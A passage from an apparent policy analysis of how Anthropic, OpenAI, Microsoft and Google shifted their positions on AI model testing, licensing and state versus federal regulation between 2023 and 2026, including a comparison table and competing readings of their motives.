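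Meanwhile, the state laws have begun to serve as a national standard. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, describes the three laws as very similar apart from Illinois's audits. A developer that sells its models nationwide has to meet the strictest of them, which weakens the complaint about a patchwork. That complaint may grow stronger if other states write different rules.

The Senate draft described earlier would override state laws and, in return, let the federal government block unsafe models. It would test the companies' support for these duties more severely than any state bill has, because a regulator could act before a model is released. Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed federal frameworks in 2026 that are firmer on model testing than their comments to NTIA, but OpenAI's omits the requirement to get permission that was central to its licensing proposal. Google and Microsoft have voluntarily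 agreed to federal testing.

| Company | Main position in 2023 | Later conduct | Result | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compulsory outside red teaming once testers were available | Resisted state-set test standards in 2024; backed Illinois's audits and proposed compulsory evaluators in 2026 | Narrowed, then largely restored | Fixed rules were premature in a young field |
| OpenAI | Voluntary testing now, licences for future models | Opposed SB 1047; proposed a voluntary federal scheme in 2025; backed Illinois's audits in 2026 | Reversed on licences, firmer on testing | Frontier rules should be federal |
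| Microsoft | Licences for models and data centres | Opposed SB 1047; signed the EU code | Narrowed | Not reported for SB 1047 |
| Google | Existing regulators, with no known duty to test general-purpose models | Opposed SB 1047; signed the EU code | Held | State and EU rules could hold back AI |

### Cheap support or bad drafts

On a cynical reading, the companies supported strict duties in 2023 because no law was imminent. OpenAI's record on licences fits this reading best. If it had objected to SB 1047 only because California was the wrong government to act, it should have asked Washington for the same duties. Instead, when the new administration invited proposals a few months later, OpenAI asked for a voluntary scheme and protection from state law. Microsoft's opposition to a bill containing the customer checks it had itself backed also fits, though its reasons for opposing the bill might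 change that judgement.

Another possibility is that the companies objected to particular drafts and not to the duties. Anthropic's letters are the best evidence for this. The company listed its objections clause by clause and became more favourable once legislators had met about half of them. In 2024 it said that stricter rules might suit a more mature industry in two or three years, and two years later it backed compulsory audits. But it also objected to the state setting any standard for testing, which is hard to describe as a complaint about drafting.

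Both companies supported an audit duty in Illinois that was about to become law, which counts against the cynical reading. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the audits check whether a company follows rules it wrote itself, the fines are small, and a company that expects a popular bill to pass may support it to influence the details. By 2026 both companies were also paying for or hosting outside assessors, so a legal duty would have added less to their costs than to the costs of rivals without outside assessors.

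Timing explains some of what the two readings do not. OpenAI stopped supporting licensing after a president hostile to regulation took office, and supported compulsory testing again in 2026, when models had become much more capable and the White House had begun to test them. Anthropic's requests also became firmer as outside evaluators became easier to find. The duty that would burden both companies most is letting an outsider stop a release, and neither has yet had to take a position on an enacted American law that imposes it.
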